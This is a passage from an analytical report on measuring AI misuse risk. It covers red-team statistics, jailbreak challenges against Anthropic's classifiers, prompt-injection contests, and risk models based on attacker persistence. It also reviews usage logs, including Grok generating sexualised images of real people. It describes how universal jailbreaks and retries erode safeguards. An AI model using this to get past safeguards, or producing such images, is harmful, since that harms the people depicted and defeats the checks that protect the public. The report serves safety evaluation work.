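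The number of attempts in a test can also exaggerate how much evidence the test contains. If one person's method fails against a safeguard, the next attempt by the same person will probably fail too, so it adds less information than an attempt by somebody new. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would estimate the average success rate equally well. If tester *i* makes *n*ᵢ attempts, the attempts total *n*, and any two attempts by the same tester have correlation *ρ*, the effective sample size is

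*n*² / (*n* + *ρ* × the sum of *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) over all testers).

The next table uses an invented correlation of 0.1 and assumes that all 1,000 attempts fail. The last column gives the highest success rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time, if the effective sample size were the actual number of independent attempts.

| Who makes the 1,000 attempts | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the success rate |
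|---|---|---|
| 1,000 testers, 1 each | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 testers, 10 each | 526 | 0.6% |
| 10 testers, 100 each | 92 | 3.2% |
| 1 tester with 900 and 1 with 100 | 12 | 22% |
| 1 tester with 1,000 | 10 | 26% |

A developer who treats the fourth row as 1,000 independent attempts would report a success rate below 0.3%, even though the data may be compatible with a rate of about 22%.

That 22% is a rule of thumb, because the formula describes how much an average varies, while the chance of seeing no successes depends on how testers differ. If their chances of success follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the limit for two testers is about 5%. If some testers can never succeed and the others all have equal chances, the limit is about 26%.

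The figure is plainly too pessimistic if 100 different people made the other 100 attempts. The formula still gives an effective sample of about 12, but those 100 attempts are independent of one another and, on their own, put an upper limit of about 3% on the rate. The pooled average is so uninformative because one person's attempts get nine-tenths of the weight. A developer in this position would learn more by discarding most of that person's attempts than by averaging all the attempts, and more still by recruiting new testers.

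A few people can produce most of the attacks in a real red-teaming programme. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early programme at Anthropic that collected 38,961 attacks, each a short conversation, from 324 crowdworkers. About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Some workers were much more effective than others, and some reused a template with a word or two changed, which made sense because they were paid by the task. If the correlation within workers was 0.1, the attacks gave no more information than about 760 independent ones would have.

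Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the prolific and the especially skilled workers had distorted their comparison between types of model, and found that the main results held. But while testing the models informally themselves, they found a successful kind of attack that was not among the nearly 39,000 they had collected.

### Results counted by person

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system at its developer's invitation, has since become more demanding. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month programme at Anthropic against a model with classifiers screening its inputs and outputs. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. From 800 applications, Anthropic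 invited 405 people. It counts 183 of them as active and estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

Participants submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, even by a lenient standard that required half the detail an unprotected model gives. Sharma and colleagues also combined all the reports from each participant, since a real attacker could use several methods. By the stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the most successful participant got answers to six of the ten questions.

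None of the 183 participants succeeded. If their results were independent, that is compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.6%. The prototype classifiers were also unusually strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic from Anthropic's chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about a version that customers would tolerate.

Shortly afterwards Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak.

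Four successes among 339 participants is a per-user rate of 1.2%, while four among 300,000 chats is about one in 75,000. The per-user rate is much more useful to a developer assessing the risk from determined attackers. It may somewhat overstate the success rate among everyone who tried, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, which suggests that the count leaves out anyone who failed it. The result also depended on how long the challenge ran, since it would have recorded no successes if it had ended after five days.

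Later work at Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports high-risk vulnerabilities per query. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the oldest of four systems, 2 in 226,000 and 5 in 569,000 against two intermediate designs, and 1 in 198,000 against the newest. The rate per thousand queries fell from 0.019 for the oldest system to 0.005 for the newest.

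The improvement over the oldest system is plausible, but these counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the newest system were as vulnerable as the design in which testers found 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, they would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about half the time, even if every query were independent. The effective sample is smaller than 198,000 because one person can send thousands of related queries.

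Testers' skill can also matter more than the number of queries. Testers in the bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to one design and found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The original testers might not have found these jailbreaks even with another half a million queries.

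Public competitions bring in more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, with more than 62,000 successes. That is roughly 900 attempts per person and a success rate of 3.4% per attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. The later contest tested prompt injections, which come from outsiders, so its results are relevant to how skill varies between people but do not measure misuse by the system's own users.

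Neither average shows how many people were behind the successes. Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. In four of these groups, every attack came from one person, a different person each time. The largest group contained 63 successful attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. A count by attempt includes all 63 as separate successes, although they came from one participant's idea.

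A discovery like that also undermines the assumption that users succeed or fail independently. If the participant had published the method, hundreds of people with no particular skill could have used it, and a per-user success rate measured the week before would have been out of date.

A per-user rate also depends heavily on the task. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* describes a contest in which about 98% of active players completed the introductory task and only about 34% completed the final one. In the Anthropic programme, by the lenient standard, four reports contained answers to the hardest question and more than thirty contained answers to the easiest. A developer who asks what share of people can break a safeguard has to specify what those people are trying to get from the model.

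### Whom paid testers represent

A paid tester's success shows that a safeguard can fail. If all the paid testers fail, the conclusion depends on how closely they resemble the people the developer is worried about. Some differences make testers more likely to succeed than those people, and others make them less likely.

Testers have some advantages that attackers lack. In the public challenge, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could only find out by trying to follow the instructions, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix any weakness those users had found. In the earlier programme, Sharma and colleagues described the system's design to participants, told them which answers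 had passed, and let them resubmit.

A tester's success can also overstate the risk. Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers got their points for being long or for answering a vaguer, more innocent question, and would have been little use to someone trying to make a weapon.

Other differences make testers weaker than the attackers who matter most. Participants in the earlier programme could claim payment once they got answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to push further. Sharma and colleagues say that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. A state-backed group could spend longer and combine AI skills with expertise in weapons. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to judge the answers they received, so they suggest bringing in specialist organisations.

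Paid programmes are a particularly bad guide to how persistent real users are, because a tester's number of attempts depends on the prize, the deadline and the rate of pay. Crowdworkers paid per task have a reason to send many easy attacks, while someone competing for a single large prize may give up once another person seems sure to win. The large share of attacks that came from 50 of Ganguli and colleagues' workers is therefore no evidence that misuse by real users is similarly concentrated. Results also depend on who is counted as a participant. Sharma and colleagues counted people as active only if they had made at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. This is sensible for estimating effort, but it makes nearly everyone in the count a persistent user by definition.

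Testers also can't show how many people want to do harm. Anthropic used a language model to score most applicants to the earlier programme on effort, skill and ethics, and invited those with high scores, so it deliberately screened out some of the people a safeguard is meant to stop. Without knowing how many attackers there are, testers couldn't predict how many would succeed, even if they measured the success rate perfectly. If 1.2% of determined attackers can get through, about one would succeed in a population with 100 of them, and about 120 in a population with 10,000.

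## Risk models built around the actor

A developer also needs to estimate how many people will try to cause harm, and how long each will keep trying, to turn testers' results into an estimate of risk. Clymer and colleagues do this in their example safety case, a structured argument that a hypothetical AI assistant adds less than some agreed amount of risk. Each "misuse attempt" they count is a project lasting more than two weeks, in which a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 tries to cause large-scale harm.

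### Time as the price of causing harm

The model treats time as the price of causing harm. For one route to harm, experts estimate the number of projects per year, *a*, and the expected damage from a successful one, *D*, in deaths or dollars. They also estimate how long people will work before they stop. Clymer and colleagues call this the "willingness to pay" distribution, and *f*(*t*) is its density at time *t*. Finally, *p*(*t*) is the chance that a project succeeds if the person spends time *t* on it. The expected damage per year is

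*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across people who stop at different times.

There are three versions of the success curve: *p*₀ for a world without the model, *p*₁ for a model that answers every request, and *p*₂ for the same model with safeguards. The uplift is the risk calculated with *p*₂ minus the risk calculated with *p*₀. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without the model contains *p*₁. This appears to be a slip, since the subtraction would then compare the safeguarded model with the unprotected one.)

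Experts estimate *p*₁ partly from tests of what the unprotected model can do. Clymer and colleagues then derive *p*₂ by adding the time that safeguards cost. Suppose a person with an unprotected model makes *Q* harmful requests per week, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks. If getting past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra weeks for those requests, then

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

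Safeguards delay a person's success without changing what the person can eventually achieve. If six weeks with the unprotected model give a 0.4% chance of success and the safeguards add five weeks, the person reaches 0.4% after eleven weeks, by which time many people would have given up. The delay *E*(*r*) comes from records of how many of a fixed set of requests red-teamers had fulfilled after each period of work. Because some red-teamers are faster than others, *E*(*r*) is a random variable, and the calculation has to average over it.

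### A delay that stops most people

In an invented example, 100 people each start a project every year. Ninety give up after six weeks and ten continue for a year. With the unprotected model, the chance of success is zero for the first two weeks and then rises by 0.1 percentage points per week. Without the model, it rises by 0.02 points per week. The table compares two safeguards. One takes up five weeks of each person's time, once, and the other doubles the time that every request takes.

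| Expected successes per year | 90 people who stop after 6 weeks | 10 people who continue for 52 weeks | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.072 | 0.100 | 0.172 |
| Unprotected model | 0.360 | 0.500 | 0.860 |
| Safeguard that costs 5 weeks once | 0.072 | 0.450 | 0.522 |
| Safeguard that doubles the time per request | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.330 |

The one-off delay makes the model useless to the 90 people who stop early. They would have one week left to use it, so the table is calculated as if they work without it. (Under the equation alone, they would waste five weeks and do worse than if the model didn't exist.) The ten persistent people lose only an eighth of the benefit they got from the unprotected model, and they account for all of the remaining uplift of 0.35 expected successes a year. The delay would have to reach 40 weeks before the model stopped helping them.

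A safeguard that imposes a one-off delay is slightly better than one that adds time to every request against people who stop after six weeks, but it allows nearly twice as many successes by people who continue for a year. Having to find a universal jailbreak delays someone roughly once, because they can reuse it for every later request. The time per request rises when each request takes fresh work to get past the safeguards. A developer therefore needs to know how the delay grows with the number of requests, and could rank the two safeguards in the wrong order after testing them for only a few weeks.

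### Bans as lost time

Clymer and colleagues treat account bans as another delay. If the developer kept banning its red-teamers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and their results would vary more. So in the main evaluation, the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to regain access despite identity checks. Experts then adjust that time for illegal methods the team can't try.

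If a ban delays someone by one week, that is a sixth of a six-week project but only about 2% of a year-long one. To slow persistent people significantly, bans would have to recur throughout a project. This scoring also leaves out the more serious consequences of getting caught. The hypothetical developer reports the worst cases to the authorities, and an arrest would end a project rather than delay it.

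The risk estimate supports only part of the safety case. The developer must also argue that the assistant adds no significant risk except by helping novices along the chosen route, that red-teamers are on average more competent than those novices, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The calculation excludes experts and organised groups, so a low result is not evidence that they pose little risk.

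### When safeguards fail for everyone at once

After release, far more people look for jailbreaks than before. Many who find a jailbreak have no harmful project of their own, but they may share what they found. The hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming throughout the deployment and promises to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the agreed limit.

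To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which projects start at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. People who are partway through a project keep the progress they have made. The simulation finds the point on the unprotected curve that matches their current chance of success, and moves them along that curve from there. With the paper's example parameters, the risk passed the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response would be in time. (The published pseudo-code appears to count progress made before the jailbreak twice. If the simulation itself did the same, it overstated the risk and the true lag is longer.)

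The lag exists because projects take a long time. In the invented example, if the safeguard that doubles the time per request failed for four weeks, a person who works for a year would get the equivalent of 28 weeks with the unprotected model instead of 26. Their chance of success would rise from 2.4% to 2.6%. If the safeguard failed in week 20 and nobody repaired it, the chance would rise to 4.0%.

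This argument depends on people needing the model for as long as the project lasts. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more. A repair four weeks later would hardly affect someone who could collect all the answers in one afternoon and work from them for months.

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic makes a similar assumption about biological weapons, expecting that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It is therefore less concerned about jailbreaks that work only briefly. Anthropic concedes that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, in which case it is less confident in its safeguards. It had found no publicly known universal jailbreak for its strongest safeguards since May 2025, but fixing the ones testers found privately took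 longer than it had hoped.

Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had been off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The company then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Even perfect red-team results would not have revealed the gap, because they cover only the safeguards that the testers faced.

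### Small losses over many steps

In an appendix to their paper on Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues model what happens within a project, which the uplift model doesn't describe. In their simplified model, a project is a chain of steps that must all succeed. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time if the person gets an answer as detailed as an unprotected model would give, 50% with half that detail, and 5% with less. Based on their most successful tester, they also assume that someone facing the classifiers gets full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the other 40%. The average chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%.

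The drop from 95% to 77% compounds with each step. Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the project falls from 0.95^50, or about 7.7%, with the unprotected model to 0.77^50, or about 0.0002%, with the classifiers. This is about a 36,000-fold reduction. Sharma and colleagues simulated the process and report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

They present this as an illustration and list its weaknesses. Real steps depend on one another and vary in difficulty, and attackers may have different skills and resources from the testers. They also say that non-experts could probably recover from some errors by asking further questions, which matters a great deal for persistent users. The next table assumes that a person notices when a step has failed and can repeat it with the same chance of success.

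| Tries allowed per step | Chance of completing 50 steps, unprotected | Chance of completing 50 steps, with classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000-fold |
| 2 | 88% | 6.6% | about 13-fold |
| 3 | 99% | 54% | less than 2-fold |

With three tries per step, nearly all of the reduction is gone. This estimate is too pessimistic for real laboratory work, where a failed step can waste weeks and a novice may not notice the failure until much later. A second try may also fail for the same reason as the first. Retries take time, so people who continue for a year get many more of them than people who give up early. The classifiers may therefore be a huge obstacle for most people but a much smaller one for the most persistent.

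### How much the assumptions matter

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

These models assume that projects are independent. Expected values add up even when events are linked, so the estimate of expected damage can hold without this assumption, provided that each project's chance of success is right. Independence does affect the chance that anyone succeeds. In the example with doubled request times, the expected number of successes is 0.33 a year, and independent projects would give about a 28% chance of at least one. If projects tended to succeed together, perhaps because people shared a method, the same average would come from fewer bad years with more successes in each, which would matter to a government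 preparing for emergencies.

The number of projects per year is also fixed, whether or not the model exists. But a capable model might lead people to start who otherwise never would have. If it attracted another 100 people willing to work for six weeks, they would add 0.1 expected successes to the uplift, which is about 0.16 when request times are doubled. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, its summary of the paper, the UK AI Security Institute expects the number of actors trying to evade safeguards to increase during deployment. The developer could allow for this by choosing a larger *a*, but it would have to guess how much larger.

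The equations also assume the same distribution of delays for everyone, so they don't allow for persistent people being better at getting past safeguards. Suppose the ten persistent people in the example lost no time to the safeguard that doubles request times, while everyone else took slightly longer, leaving the average delay unchanged. Expected successes would rise from 0.33 to 0.58. Choosing skilled red-teamers helps only if they are as fast as the most persistent novices.

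The hardest input to estimate is probably the share of people who keep trying. If experts decided that 20 of the 100 people, rather than 10, would continue for a year, the uplift that remains after the one-off delay would double. Nobody has good data on this share, and asking more experts may only average more guesses. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn against combining many cautious assumptions, because a developer that raises false alarms burdens itself for no benefit.

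They accept that the approach fits poorly when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. The developer may then have no time to respond, a problem they leave open. A cyberattack that takes an afternoon would be an example. Their reply about time also covers only routes to harm that take days or weeks of interaction with the model.

### Models that count actors

Other risk models include the number of actors explicitly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, multiplies four factors: the number of actors, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. It estimates actors and attacks separately because AI can both lead more people to attack and let each of them attack faster.

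The separation makes estimating easier, but the product depends on the total number of attacks, so concentrating them among a few actors changes the result only if the chance of success or the damage differs between actors. The method allows for this with separate scenarios for different kinds of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine security experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and the researchers also used language models as simulated experts. The human experts disagreed much more about how AI would change the number of actors, attacks per actor and damage than about how it would change the chances of success, partly because probabilities, unlike counts, can't exceed 1. The researchers advise against using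 their exact figures for decisions. They also found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weaker or stronger attackers more.

For biological weapons, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that uplift depends heavily on the actor. A lone actor gains information but still lacks practical skill, while a group can pool skills and equipment. States may gain less relative to their already high capabilities, but even a small gain could matter more for a state than for other actors. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. Few evaluations seem to do so, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes more detailed profiling of attackers as underexplored.

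Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models the risk that individuals or very small groups try to start an epidemic. The model starts from counts of people with different training: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. For each group, Righetti estimates the share who could make a virus and the share who would try in a given year. If AI became good enough to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0% (90% interval: 0.15% to 13%). Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters gave similar median estimates, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

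Multiplying Righetti's central estimates gives a rough idea of who would carry out attacks. Before AI, people with biology doctorates make up about 7% of those able to make a virus, but about half of those both able and willing to try. With AI coaching, their share of the able and willing falls to about a tenth because many less-trained people become able. These shares leave out the chance that someone catches them first. In these estimates, AI spreads the risk over many more people, whereas the delay in the earlier example concentrated it in the few who persist. The model counts whether a person tries in a given year, not how many times, so it can't measure how much persistence adds to the risk.

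Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common risk limits for AI companies based on the yearly number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success. Their formula has no separate count of actors. They chose the cyberattack inputs themselves as illustrations. They give no figure for biological risk because they consider the evidence too limited. The upper end of Righetti's interval is about 85 times the lower end, so Righetti and Anterola's group may disagree more about whether such an uncertain number is worth having than about the evidence.

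## How concentrated misuse is in logs of real use

Risk models have to assume how many people will seek harmful help and how often each will come back. A log that links requests to users can show both, at least for harms common enough to measure. Few such logs are public, and the most informative one so far concerns sexualised images of real people.

### Sexualised images on X

Grok is a chatbot that users of the social network X can call into a public thread to reply there. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Of the conversations in which Grok had made an image, they could still retrieve the images for 50,041. A language model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526 cases in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of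 a real person and Grok had produced one.

The per-query rate is therefore 3.05%. Of the 19,998 users who asked for an image, 839 had at least one confirmed case, a per-user rate of 4.2%. The per-user rate is higher because those 839 users averaged 1.8 confirmed cases each, while all users who asked for an image averaged 2.5 image conversations.

An average of 1.8 sounds like little repetition, but it hides large differences.

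| Users with a confirmed case | Number of users | Cases | Share of all cases | Cases per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine most active | 9 | 309 | 20% | 34 |
| Other repeat users | 161 | 548 | 36% | 3.4 |
| Users with one case | 669 | 669 | 44% | 1 |

If the 1,526 cases had been spread randomly across the 19,998 requesters, about 1,470 people would have had at least one. About 55 would have had more than one, and almost certainly nobody would have had more than four. The real distribution is clearly heavy-tailed, although perhaps partly because some users make far more images of every kind.

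If X had stopped the nine most active users before their first case, it would have prevented a fifth of the cases, but 830 users would still have had at least one. The per-user rate would have remained 4.2%. For this harm, preventing a fifth of the cases is worthwhile even though the number of users with a case barely changes, because every image can hurt the person it shows.

Moderators could not have known in advance who the nine would be. A perfect detector that banned every user right after their first case would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%, if nobody came back with a new account. Each of the other 55% was a user's first case in the data, so only a safeguard that works on a single request could have stopped it. Banning users after their second case would have prevented 34% of all cases.

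The data support Fontana and colleagues' conclusion that restrictions on repeat users could reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The study is less informative about whether users persist after refusals, because it covers only conversations in which Grok made an image. A user who got only refusals would not appear in it. The 170 repeat users all succeeded repeatedly, and some of them may never have been refused.

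The number of cases is also somewhat uncertain. A single annotator did the final review, to spare others from seeing the material. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. The user-level figures include those cases. The images from another 1,436 conversations were no longer available, perhaps partly because users or X had deleted them, and harmful images seem the most likely to have been deleted.

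The timing matters more, because X had limited image-making through Grok's account to paying subscribers in January 2026 and introduced technical restrictions on sexualised edits of real people. Fontana and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok had made millions of sexualised images in the weeks before. A craze that large, with free access, may well have drawn in many more one-time users, in which case the nine heaviest users would have made a smaller share.

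### What a sample of conversations hides

The researchers could not collect every conversation, so they used ten accounts to visit Grok's page of replies at random times and collect the most recent conversations, usually about 20 per visit. A random sample of conversations gives a fair estimate of the per-query rate, but it distorts any measure that depends on how many conversations each user had.

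The table shows what happens to users with different numbers of cases if the sample includes each conversation independently with a one-in-ten chance. The true sampling fraction is unknown.

| True number of cases | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Chance that a user in the sample seems to have only one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 19% | 95% |
| 5 | 41% | 80% |
| 20 | 88% | 31% |
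| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

In the Grok data, 669 of the 839 offenders (80%) appear only once. The sample would show the same share if every offender in the population had exactly five cases. The nine heavy users rule out such a population, but the 669 are still weak evidence of how many people really asked only once. For the same reason, the 56% of cases attributed to repeat users is probably too low.

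A sample like this also leaves out nine in ten of the people who really did ask only once, but includes nearly everyone with 100 cases. The true number of offenders is therefore probably well above 839, and the nine heaviest make up less than the 1% they do in the sample. Their share of the cases needs little correction, because sampling reduces their total and everyone else's by about the same factor. But if the sample included one conversation in ten, the nine made roughly 340 images each, not 34.

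Sampling 20 consecutive conversations at a time has partly the opposite effect. People often edit an image in several steps, so someone who sends three requests within a minute may have all three in the sample or none. Some of the 170 repeat users may have revised one picture twice in a single sitting, which is a weaker kind of repetition than returning day after day.

A detector that misses cases has the same effect as sampling. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) measures how often programmers repeat the same mistaken request, and it treats its repeat rates as lower bounds because a repeat counts only if the software detects it. The paper also warns that apparent persistence may partly reflect who kept using the chatbot. Someone with 200 conversations has far more chances to repeat a mistaken request than someone with two.

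### Fiction and toxicity in WildChat

For text, the main public source is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with the models behind ChatGPT. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering free access to people who agreed to the release of their chats. Users didn't need an account, so researchers have to track individuals by a scrambled version of their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

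In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that users asked for some kind of fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica, in 195,271 of the 573,453 English conversations (34%). Two percent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the whole collection fell to 7.1%.

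The 34% is nearly five times the per-user rate here, whereas in the Grok study the per-user rate was the higher of the two. A small group of users comes for stories repeatedly, so a developer who knew only the 34% might wrongly think that a third of users come for them.

Writing fiction is not misuse, but 67,744 of the 94,870 English conversations that automated classifiers label toxic are fiction. This suggests that a few users produce much of the toxic material, although the 80% figure covers all fiction, not just toxic fiction.

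At least 28,600 toxic conversations, or 30% of all the English conversations labelled toxic, came from the top 2% of fiction users. This holds even if every fiction conversation by the other 98% was toxic, because they made fewer than 39,100 between them. If fiction conversations by heavy and light users were equally likely to be toxic, the top 2% would account for about 57% of the toxic English conversations. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on what the heaviest users write.

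The toxicity label is also a poor measure of danger. A conversation gets the label if either of two classifiers flags any message in it, so long conversations are more likely to qualify. Zhao and colleagues report that 88.5% of the user messages flagged by one of the classifiers were sexual. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), another study of stories in WildChat, notes that some prompts fall between body humour and eroticism and are hard to classify. An erotic story about invented adults may break a company's rules without putting anyone at risk. The label could also miss a polite question about a pathogen that could do great harm.

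Heavy users also often open conversations with nearly the same prompt. Gupta and colleagues grouped opening prompts that were nearly identical. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, 42% of the average user's prompts were repeats. The rate was 69% for the most prolific 2% of these users and 85% for the ten most prolific. The most prolific user started nearly the same story about video-game characters thousands of times over several months.

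Gupta and colleagues think many of these people enjoy getting a new ending each time, although some may have been dissatisfied with earlier versions. Whatever their reasons, thousands of conversations from one user are no more independent of one another than a single tester's repeated attacks.

### Whom WildChat represents

People who seek out a free chatbot on a website for machine-learning enthusiasts may not be typical chatbot users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later and larger version of WildChat with records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, whom Microsoft could identify more reliably through logins and cookies. On a scale where zero means no difference, what people used the chatbot for differed by 0.34 between WildChat and the least active Copilot users, and by 0.26 between WildChat and the most active. The topics they discussed differed by 0.28 and 0.19,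 respectively.

WildChat therefore seems to contain unusually many heavy users, and Gupta and colleagues note that it also lacked the usage limits of an ordinary account. The 80% figure therefore can't be applied directly to ChatGPT. It could be too high or too low, because the top users' share can be lower in a population with many heavy users than in one with few.

Activity is also uneven on Copilot, where Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of days each person used it follows a power law with an exponential cut-off. Many people used it on only a few days. The number of people falls as the number of days rises, and at the very top it falls faster than a pure power law would predict. Part of this faster drop is unavoidable, since nobody can be active on more than 183 days in six months. If harmful attempts had a similar cut-off, the heaviest user in a million would make fewer of them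 than a power law fitted to a small test would suggest.

Their study also found that the most active Copilot users already differed from other users in their first conversations, and that individuals changed little afterwards. The complexity of their messages rose by 6% to 10% over their time on the service, and their task completion rate rose by at most 2%. If people who seek harmful help followed the same pattern, a heavy user might be recognisable early, and long practice would matter less than it does in the examples with learning. However, most of these Copilot users were looking up facts or drafting text, so they had less reason to change their approach than someone facing refusals. The measure of task completion was also rough, since two human annotators agreed on only 62% of the conversations they both checked.

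Like accounts, IP addresses can make use look either more or less concentrated than it is. One person may use different addresses at home, at work and on a phone, and Zhao and colleagues found that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. A university or company may put hundreds of people behind one address.

Researchers try to correct both faults, but each correction involves a guess. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses in the same state or region that had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. They warn that this can wrongly combine people who used the same template. It may also exaggerate how repetitive heavy users are, because the addresses were merged for having similar prompts.

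To exclude shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, and addresses with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses (about 0.17%) but 677,000 conversations (about 21%). Some of those addresses were surely offices or automated programs, but others may have been the heavy individual users that a study of concentration is meant to find. Without this sensible-looking rule, their conversations would count as evidence of concentration.

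*The Garden of Forking Prompts* uses a version of WildChat from which the creators had removed some users who asked to be taken out. Because 2% of fiction users produce most of the fiction in the dataset, removing even a few prolific writers could noticeably change the totals.

### Toxic posts on Twitter and Reddit

The evidence for concentration is weaker on social media, where there are many more users to study. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) studied 58.5 million tweets from 4.4 million users in conversations around five news outlets and candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections. They used a classifier to find toxic tweets, meaning rude or disrespectful ones that might drive people out of a discussion. Between 41% and 44% of users had posted at least one. They concluded that most of the toxicity came from many mildly or moderately toxic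 users rather than a few extreme ones.

They reached this conclusion by grouping users by how many toxic tweets each had posted, with each group covering a wider range than the last. The moderately toxic groups each posted 15% to 18% of all toxic tweets, more than any other group. If a few extreme users had posted most of the toxic tweets, the most toxic groups would have had much larger shares.

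But a distribution can pass this test and still be heavy-tailed. If 1,024 users wrote one toxic tweet each, 512 wrote two, 256 wrote four, and so on up to a single user who wrote 1,024, each of the eleven groups would contribute the same 9% of the total. Yet the 15 most toxic users, fewer than 1% of the 2,047, would have written 36% of the toxic tweets. The Twitter result rules out domination by a handful of people, but the top users' share could still be similar to the one on Grok.

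Classifier errors may also have made toxicity look more dispersed than it was. When Saveski and colleagues compared the classifier with human judgements, it agreed with them about 82% of the time. Some of the tweets it wrongly flagged will have come from ordinary users with no other flagged tweets, who were then counted as mildly toxic.

The main result for Reddit, a network of discussion forums, again suggests that toxic comments come from a broad group. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, identified 929,000 accounts, 3.1% of the total, that posted about 14 million toxic comments over 18 months. They could sort just over half of these accounts into types. Accounts they call occasional abusers made up 71% of the sorted accounts and wrote about 70% of the toxic comments. Serial abusers made up 4.3% and wrote only 3.1%.

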